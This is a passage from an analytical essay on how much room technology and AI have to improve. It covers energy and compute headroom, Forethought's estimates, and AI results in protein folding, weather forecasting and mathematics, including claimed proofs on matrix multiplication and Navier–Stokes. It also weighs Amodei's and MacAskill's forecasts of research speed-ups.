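AI could also use more chips, as long as there is energy to run them. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude.

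Forethought's factor of 3,000 is possible only in a strict physical sense. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), about 8,600 times the 633 exajoules of energy the world uses. But only about half of that sunlight gets through to the surface, and most of it falls on the sea. Solar panels of 27 per cent efficiency covering all land would supply about 340 times the energy people now use, or nearly 2,000 times the electricity. Forethought's factor is therefore about right for electricity, but only if the land is used for nothing else. If panels covered a tenth of the land, chip production would have room to grow by about 4 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

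Fusion power would need less land, but it would add heat that the Earth does not already receive. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this heat would bring the planet to the boiling point of water, but life would become difficult much earlier. By their formula, fusion plants producing 3,000 times today's energy would warm the Earth by nearly 30 °C.

Far more energy is available beyond the Earth. The Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so collectors surrounding the Sun could capture about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives. Forethought counts this as a further 9 orders of magnitude. The collectors would have to be a swarm in separate orbits, since a solid shell would be unstable and no material could support it.

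Exponential growth in energy demand would use up even this much room fairly quickly. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, in about 300 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in about 1,000 years the whole output of the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could make electricity use grow by 15 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use would reach the same two levels in about 60 and 200 years.

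### The software estimate

Forethought expects better software to add about 12 orders of magnitude, which is its largest and least certain figure for any change on Earth. No law of physics gives a limit here, so Forethought starts from the human brain, which it estimates does about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. It assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, if the increase in training operations from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a trained GPT-6 is about as useful per operation as a brain, the brain learns 5 orders of magnitude more efficiently.

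Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, based on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, because the brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their time studying, often from poor material, and the brain evolved through blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training computation. If training took 10²⁷ operations and everything else stayed the same, the 5 would become 3 and the total would become 10. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain. It corresponds to about 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, and serious estimates of the brain's speed range from about a hundred times lower to a hundred times higher.

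The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain's starting design. This matters less for the limit itself, because an AI that started with an equally good design could presumably learn as efficiently. But it matters a lot for reaching the limit, because researchers, or an AI, would first have to find that design.

The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgment about how much better than a brain a learner could be. The resulting range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a million, which is lost when only the midpoint is given. The argument does support the conclusion that today's training methods are probably far from the best possible, because brains learn a great deal from far fewer examples.

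Mathematicians may now know the exact limit for some individual calculations. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a proof in November that the best possible exponent is 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, the number of multiplications would fall from 10¹² to about 10⁹, times some constant.

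The constant could cancel the whole gain, which is why earlier methods with low exponents were useless in practice. Root.cz also notes that the benefit depends on how well the new algorithms run on real hardware. OpenAI made a similar claim about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into pure tones. The standard method takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* measurements, and the claimed optimum is about *N*√(log *N*). Even for a billion measurements, that would be only about five times faster.

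If the proofs hold, they set fundamental limits on two calculations but only a design limit on AI, because a future AI might not depend on multiplying matrices.

Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by a total of 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, and by 32 with all of the Sun's energy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year, through better chips (a factor of 1.5), more spending (2.5) and better software (3). At that rate, it would reach the Earth-based limit in about 23 years. However, these figures measure computation, not what AI can achieve with it. If each further gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, 23 orders of magnitude would bring only 23 such gains.

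### How uneven the headroom is

Most technologies have much less room to improve than computing. Solar cells show that how much room is left can depend on which limit you choose. An ordinary cell uses one light-absorbing material, in which a photon needs a certain minimum energy to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through, and any energy above the minimum turns into heat. A material with a low minimum therefore uses more of the photons but gets less energy from each.

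In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single light-absorbing material. In ordinary sunlight, the best such material could convert about 33.7 per cent of the energy into electricity, while the limit for silicon is about 29.4 per cent. Engineers can exceed these figures by stacking materials in a tandem cell, in which the top layer absorbs the energetic photons and lets the others through to the layer below. With unlimited layers and strongly concentrated sunlight, the limit is about 87 per cent.

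The table compares limits with approximate records, some of which may since have improved slightly.

| Technology and measure | Best so far | Limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motor, efficiency | 99% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Silicon solar cell, efficiency | 28% | 29.4% | 1.05 |
| Solar cell with one layer of any material | 29% | 33.7% | 1.2 |
| Solar cell with two layers | 35% | 45% | 1.3 |
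| Solar cell with any number of layers, concentrated light | 48% | 87% | 1.8 |
| Spacecraft, speed | 0.064% of light speed | Light speed | 1,600 |
| AI chip, operations per joule | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |
| Two-terabyte memory card, bits stored | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

No AI could make a large electric motor even 2 per cent more efficient than the best today, though it might make one cheaper or lighter. The last row uses the Bekenstein bound for an object with the memory card's size and mass. Only a black hole reaches that bound, so the enormous figure is no use for predicting how much memory cards will improve.

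### Could technology level off soon?

The astronomer Robin Corbet takes the opposing view, that technology may stop advancing not far above its present level. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), he tries to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has detected other civilisations although one could have spread across the Galaxy long ago. He suggests that a modest number of civilisations exist, all more advanced than ours, but that none has made a further leap as large as the use of electricity. In his account, they do not build energy collectors around their stars, either because they cannot or because they have no use for so much power.

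Corbet assumes this plateau because it offers an unexciting explanation for the Galaxy's silence, so the silence is only weak evidence that the plateau exists. Astronomers would also detect nothing if civilisations were extremely rare, or if advanced ones had no interest in building anything visible from afar.

He also offers evidence from Earth. Scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive by one measure, the growth of the fastest supercomputers has slowed, and Americans use less energy per person than in 1979. Solving the puzzles of physics, such as dark matter, may not lead to new technology. But a slowdown in one kind of chip does not show that computing is near its limit, just as slow progress with curved mirrors did not show that optical lithography was near its limit. American energy use fell because of what people want and how efficiently they use energy, not because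 there was too little energy to capture. None of Forethought's estimates depends on new physics.

Corbet's view is more convincing for motors, solar cells and undersea cables, which have little room left for improvement. He also accepts that if AI brings a sudden leap, it will affect the virtual world far more than the physical one, which fits the large room for improvement in chips. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, but that is no reason to think they are close to the maximum possible intelligence.

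The sharpest disagreement is over the 9 orders of magnitude from energy in space. As Corbet acknowledges, finding a swarm of collectors around another star would refute him. But a failed search would not show that such swarms are impossible to build.

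## Which apparent limits has AI already moved?

Since 2020, AI systems have done several things that experts had thought very hard or impossible. Most of these achievements removed technological limits, but a few were mathematical results about what any computer can do. Such results can reclassify a limit by disproving a presumed bound or proving a new one.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try them all. If a chain of 100 amino acids can bend in three ways at each one, it has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second.

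Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search for their final shape at random. If each amino acid could settle into its correct position independently of the others, 300 trials would be enough. Real folding is more complicated, but attractions between parts of the chain guide it towards its final shape. The number of possible shapes therefore rules out only a random search.

Proofs from the 1990s looked like a more serious obstacle. In a simplified model of folding, a protein is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many of these as possible next to one another. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can find it for every chain.

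For decades, finding a protein's structure usually meant months or years of laboratory work with X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes. Computer predictions had only limited success before the latest generation of AI, according to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026). In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

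AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins in other species instead of searching for the fold with the lowest energy. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other in the fold. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined.

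Berger and Leighton's theorem still holds, but it concerns finding the exact best fold of every possible chain, including chains that encode a difficult packing puzzle. A real protein like that would probably get stuck too, since molecules have no known way of solving NP-hard problems quickly. Cells need proteins that fold reliably, so natural selection has favoured chains without such puzzles. AlphaFold only has to be approximately right about natural proteins, and it can use evidence from related proteins that the simplified model leaves out.

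Biologists also want to know more about proteins than a predicted structure can show. In 2021, AlphaFold gave no confident prediction for 42 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, often because that part of the chain has no fixed shape. It was weaker on proteins with few known relatives, proteins that switch between shapes, and the effects of single mutations. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) predicts a range of shapes for a single chain, but no system reliably does this for the crowded mixture of molecules in a living cell. AlphaFold removed a technological limit, the time and cost of finding most protein structures, but much of what proteins do remains hard to predict.

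### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow, as they do on the billiard table. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* = *d* log₂(*E*max/*E*₀)

days, where *E*₀ is the error at the start and *E*max is the largest error a user can accept. Halving the initial error always adds another *d* days, so better instruments could in principle extend the forecast indefinitely.

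In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less forgiving, because small features change faster than large ones. An error in a single cloud can spread to its neighbours within an hour, while an error in the position of a large storm takes days to affect the next one. In the kind of turbulence he considered, each time the features are half as wide, errors take only about 0.63 times as long to spread to features twice their size. Suppose, for illustration, that spreading from features of 1,000 kilometres to features of 2,000 takes five days. An error that starts in infinitely small features then takes

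5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

to reach the largest ones. Observing ever smaller features gains less and less time, and the total never reaches two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar figure for the middle latitudes with detailed conventional simulations. They estimated that reducing today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

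This limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can say something about a season's average weather much further ahead, because slow changes in the ocean influence it.

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of fluid flow. GraphCast, a DeepMind model from 2023, instead learned from about forty years of weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and was more accurate than the main European forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It removed a technological limit rather than a fundamental one, since both kinds of forecast still lose their accuracy well within two weeks.

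In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, of the University of Washington, used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work out how each number in the starting conditions affects the later error. They used this to adjust the starting conditions for forecasts started twice a day throughout 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that accurate starting conditions would allow useful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

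Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing what the weather did next. Hindsight is acceptable in a test of what is possible in principle, but the test is weaker if the adjustments partly compensated for flaws in GraphCast, as they may have. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent after four days.

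Models of this type may also understate how fast errors grow. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig put very small errors into Pangu-Weather and found that the errors grew much more slowly than in conventional simulations. Lorenz's limit comes from the rapid growth of such errors, so a model that lacks this growth would make the atmosphere look predictable for far longer than it is. When the errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, the model behaved much more realistically.

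The 2025 experiments are good evidence that better starting conditions could improve ten-day forecasts, at least with GraphCast, but weak evidence about whether the real atmosphere can be predicted beyond two weeks. Repeating them with a model that reproduces how very small errors grow would be a better test, as would a record of successful forecasts three weeks ahead. For now, the two-week limit is a well-supported estimate, though nobody has derived it rigorously from the laws of physics.

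### Matrix multiplication

The school method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so his method can be used on the blocks and again within them. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that this takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

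For more than fifty years, nobody found a method that uses fewer than 49 multiplications, works for ordinary numbers and can be applied recursively to larger matrices. A method from 1970 needs only 46, but it relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*. This holds for numbers but not for the blocks that larger matrices are split into, so the method cannot be applied recursively.

In May 2025 DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a 48-multiplication method for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best become starting points for further changes. Within weeks, three mathematicians in France found a 48-multiplication method that does not need complex numbers.

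For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of the new method use only about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Google gained more from another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, a better way of dividing large matrices into pieces that suit the company's chips. This sped up one important operation by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The figure of 49 was the lowest anyone had achieved. A theorem that Markus Bläser published in 2003 implies that any method of this type needs at least 34 multiplications, but nobody had ruled out the numbers from 34 to 48. AlphaEvolve therefore moved a technological limit, and future methods can reduce its count of 48 by a factor of at most 48/34, or about 1.4.

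For very large *n* × *n* matrices, a method's efficiency depends mainly on its exponent, the power of *n* at which the number of operations grows. The lowest exponent that methods can reach or approach arbitrarily closely is called *ω*. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.81, and repeating the 48-multiplication method gives about 2.79. Other methods, which are faster only on enormous matrices, had lowered the known upper bound on *ω* to about 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a paper in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics lowered the bound to 2.258 in late September 2026, and that another lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

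People have checked this upper bound thoroughly. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) rewrote the proof and extended it from complex numbers to every number system with the usual four operations. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another account.

OpenAI's argument showed that suitable methods exist but did not construct them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, notes that the release gives no matrix size at which a new method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since constructed explicit methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired, but they are not necessarily fast on matrices of practical size.

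Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument cannot bring the exponent below 9/4. This is a design limit, because a different argument might do better. In November, OpenAI claimed that 9/4 is the true exponent, which, if correct, would make it a fundamental limit. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

OpenAI's lower-bound proof is by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress certain networks that test whether a list contains duplicates. Repeating the compression would eventually make them smaller than another new theorem permits.

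The same paper shows that, for any *n*, an exact calculation with *n* × *n* matrices needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 × 4 matrices this bound is only 12, weaker than Bläser's 34 for methods like AlphaEvolve's.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

The case for believing the lower bound depends largely on Lean, a program that checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

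Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to occur in the others. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to check that by reading the definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

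Maier found the formal statement of the 9/4 lower bound on the exponent short and readable, but it covers only calculations without division, while OpenAI's paper allows division. This probably makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can usually be removed without changing it. More importantly, by 30 November nobody had publicly reported running the check independently, and no specialist had published an assessment. Kasanmascheff also mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

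The proof may also contain results that OpenAI did not announce. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an intermediate step gives a new bound on circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit that detects duplicates among *n* items would need at least about *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive number *a*. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to *n*. Lean has not fully confirmed this step, and specialists still have to check it.

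Aaronson now presumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. That seems reasonable for results that have been checked in Lean, but less so for the rest. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the presumed lower limit on the time needed for 3-SAT, shows how a limit can fall without any practical effect. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For *n* switches, it is roughly

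2^(*cn* log log *n*/√(log *n*)),

where *c* is some constant. The hypothesis requires the exponent to be at least a fixed multiple of *n*. Here the multiplier, *c* log log *n*/√(log *n*), shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the hypothesis is false if the algorithm works.

But the multiplier shrinks very slowly as the number of switches grows. If *c* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million switches, while older algorithms already achieve about 0.39. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind cannot beat the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. That number has about 1,800 digits, so nobody could write such a problem down.

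Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the shortest round trip. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the gain disappears.

Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Their conclusions may still be true but need a new justification. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, suggest relying on a weaker hypothesis, which says that no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in time 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for any fixed *ε* above zero. For *ε* = 0.1 and a million switches, that exponent would be about 250,000 instead of a million. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to refute this hypothesis, which supports slightly weaker versions of many of the old conclusions.

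The evidence against the original hypothesis is strong but not yet complete. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a proof that it is false on 16 October, and that Lean accepted a version of the proof the next day. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and Brunner and colleagues also treat it as false.

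The independent review is still under way, and its leaders, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, have said nobody should take their participation as certification. Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations", and Eurasia Review still called them claims in early December.

Among experts, Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The hypothesis was always a conjecture, so its failure does not show that AI can overturn a theorem.

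### A new limit on quantum computers

By contrast, the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture establishes a limit that researchers had only presumed. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed the conjecture in 2009 while studying when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

To answer a yes-or-no question about a very long list of random bits, a computer has to look up some of the bits, and its speed is measured by the number of lookups. A quantum computer can look up many bits in superposition, which sometimes gives it an enormous advantage. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that, if their conjecture is true, it has no such advantage on most random lists.

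Aaronson (2026) outlines the argument in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. If a quantum computer makes *T* lookups, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits of the list. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from one list to another, at least one bit substantially influences its value.

An ordinary computer can therefore look up that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat. Eventually no bit has much influence, so the polynomial is nearly constant and the computer can output the probable answer. For most lists, the number of lookups is at most some fixed power of *T*.

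In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof by an internal version of Claude. The proof shows that, for a polynomial of degree *d*, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. Lean has accepted the proof, and human experts have gone through it and written their own exposition. For these reasons Aaronson believed it was correct, though he had not yet understood it himself.

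Aaronson says the new theorem rules out only a kind of quantum speed-up that he and most of his colleagues did not expect to exist. He was replying to a computer scientist who wrote on social media that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern instead of random data, or to simulating molecules. Even with random data, quantum computers can have an exponential advantage on tasks whose answer is more than a yes or no.

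### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and weather forecasters use versions of them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed at some point growing without limit. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a flow can blow up in finite time. Its example is a vortex that narrows and spins ever faster, although the total energy stays finite. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

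NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof as of September, but this is not evidence against it, because the institute's rules require publication and a wait of at least two years before it awards a prize.

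Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules allow a smooth outside force in a proof of blow-up. But if OpenAI's argument depends on such a force, the same question remains open for a fluid without one.

The result rules out any theorem that guarantees smooth flow in every case the problem covers. It doesn't mean that water can reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and stop being accurate when the vortex is about as narrow as the distance between molecules. Better models of turbulence might eventually follow, but probably only after people understand the proof.

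The table shows how far others had confirmed each claim by early December 2026, according to these accounts.

| Claim | Effect | Lean | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponent is at most 9/4 | Lowers the best known upper bound | Accepted for complex numbers | Several people rewrote or extended the proof |
| Matrix exponent is at least 9/4 | Establishes a limit | OpenAI reports a proof without division | No specialist assessment by 30 November |
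| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Removes a presumed limit | Accepted with a slightly slower algorithm | Simpler human proofs, formal review under way |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | Establishes a limit | Accepted | Experts understood it and wrote an exposition |
| Navier–Stokes flow can blow up | Rules out a general proof of smoothness | OpenAI reports a proof | Mathematicians believed it in September, no prize awarded |

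### Limits on AI and limits on the world

Benchmark records are also evidence that AI has improved, but they measure something else. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI had removed or corrected faulty problems, but these changes cannot explain most of the increase.

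The people who set these problems already knew the answers, so the limit that kept AI systems from solving most of Tier 4 before 2026 did not apply to mathematicians. When GPT-6 Astra solved the problems, it showed a new AI capability but did not add to what people knew. New knowledge did come from the 48-multiplication method and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which no person or machine had found before.

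According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted that a week before Alpöge announced the proof, forecasters still did not expect one until 2035. The proof therefore showed that those forecasters had underestimated AI.

An AI that solves problems with known answers can still expand what people can do with a fixed budget and deadline. If it can do in an hour a calculation that would take a specialist weeks, a research group can attempt projects it previously lacked the time or money for. A benchmark score alone does not measure how much this helps, because it leaves out the cost of running the AI, the time people spend checking its work, and how often projects involve problems like those in the test.

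## How quickly could AI deliver what physics allows?

Forecasters can use physics to judge whether a machine is possible, but not how long it will take to arrive. In 1964, RAND's experts expected fusion power by 1986. The laws of nature allowed it then, as they do now, but in 2026 it is still not available. The timing depends on how long it takes to find a design, build it, test it and persuade people to use it. AI could make finding a design much faster, but the other steps may still take most of the time.

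### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes a time *T*. AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The new time is

*T* × [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*],

so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*].

As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*) without exceeding it. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the speed-up from adding processors to a computer has a similar limit.

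In an example with invented numbers, a drug programme lasts ten years, with four spent finding and preparing a drug and six on trials in patients. If AI cannot shorten the trials, *s* is 0.4. An AI that does the first part ten times faster cuts the programme to 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. An infinitely fast AI would save less than five months more, because the trials would still take six years, and the speed-up would be 1.67.

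The ceiling rises if AI makes some of the trials unnecessary, because that increases *s* in the formula. Suppose AI finds a blood test that reliably predicts whether patients will recover, and regulators accept the test in place of three years of waiting. The ceiling then rises from 1.67 to 3.3. If only one year of trials remains, the ceiling rises to 10.

The formula also applies only to the delay before one drug arrives, not to the rate at which drugs arrive. The same distinction applied to the Atlantic steamers. An AI could prepare a hundred drugs at once, and with enough patients and clinics, a hundred trials could run side by side. Patients would still wait six years for the first drug, but many more would follow.

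### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates how much AI could speed up progress in medicine. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants. He expects shortages of other resources to limit what this AI can achieve, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

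Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, no matter how clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what people may do. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

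Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. Given time, an AI might develop cell experiments that replace animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. He therefore expects the other limits to matter most at first and less later, though they may never disappear.

Trials are slow, he argues, largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports him on this. To detect reliably that a drug changes a death rate, researchers need roughly

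16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the difference between the death rates with and without the drug, and *p* is their average. A drug that cuts deaths from 50 to 45 per cent needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one that cuts them from 50 to 10 per cent needs about 20.

A smaller trial is easier to fill, but the disease still takes just as long to run its course. Small trials also miss rare harms. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people.

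Amodei cites the trials of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved after nine months, as an example of how fast trials can be. He thinks two months should have been enough, and he assumes about a year per drug in his forecast. But the vaccine trials went quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. In a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later, cases would accumulate much more slowly.

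Amodei predicts that AI will let biology as a whole make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few scientists keep making them, many could have been made years earlier, and most do not depend on one another. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century's progress in one year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

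His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He says people had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 biologists had seen only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 researchers worked out that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, in 2007 experiments confirmed that these stretches protected the bacteria, and in 2012 researchers showed how to use the system to cut chosen DNA. An AI might have noticed the match as soon as enough viral sequences were available. The later steps needed laboratory work, so greater intelligence alone would have saved only part of the 25 years.

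### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar prediction for technology in general. They think a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not once AI systems can do about as much research as all human researchers combined.

Their model has to account for new ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at a roughly constant rate. Each researcher therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to growth in 2020 as in 1930.

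If *A* is the level of technology, *S* the total research effort and *α* a constant, the growth rate in the model is

*g* = *αS*^*λ*/*A*^*β*.

The exponent *λ* is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse take *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues. With these values, research effort has to rise about ninefold each time technology doubles to keep *g* the same.

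To make *g* ten times its usual value, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, instead of today's 4 per cent, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Over ten years, that growth multiplies research effort by another factor of 29, for a total increase of about 600-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide far more. They estimate that each year a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper to run and the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5 times, so research effort from AI grows 25-fold. In their conservative scenario, once AI catches up with human researchers, its research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still comes to ten million-fold in a decade.

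Research also needs laboratories, equipment and hands. Wages make up about 70 per cent of research spending in the United States, so the two authors replace *S* with

*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3,

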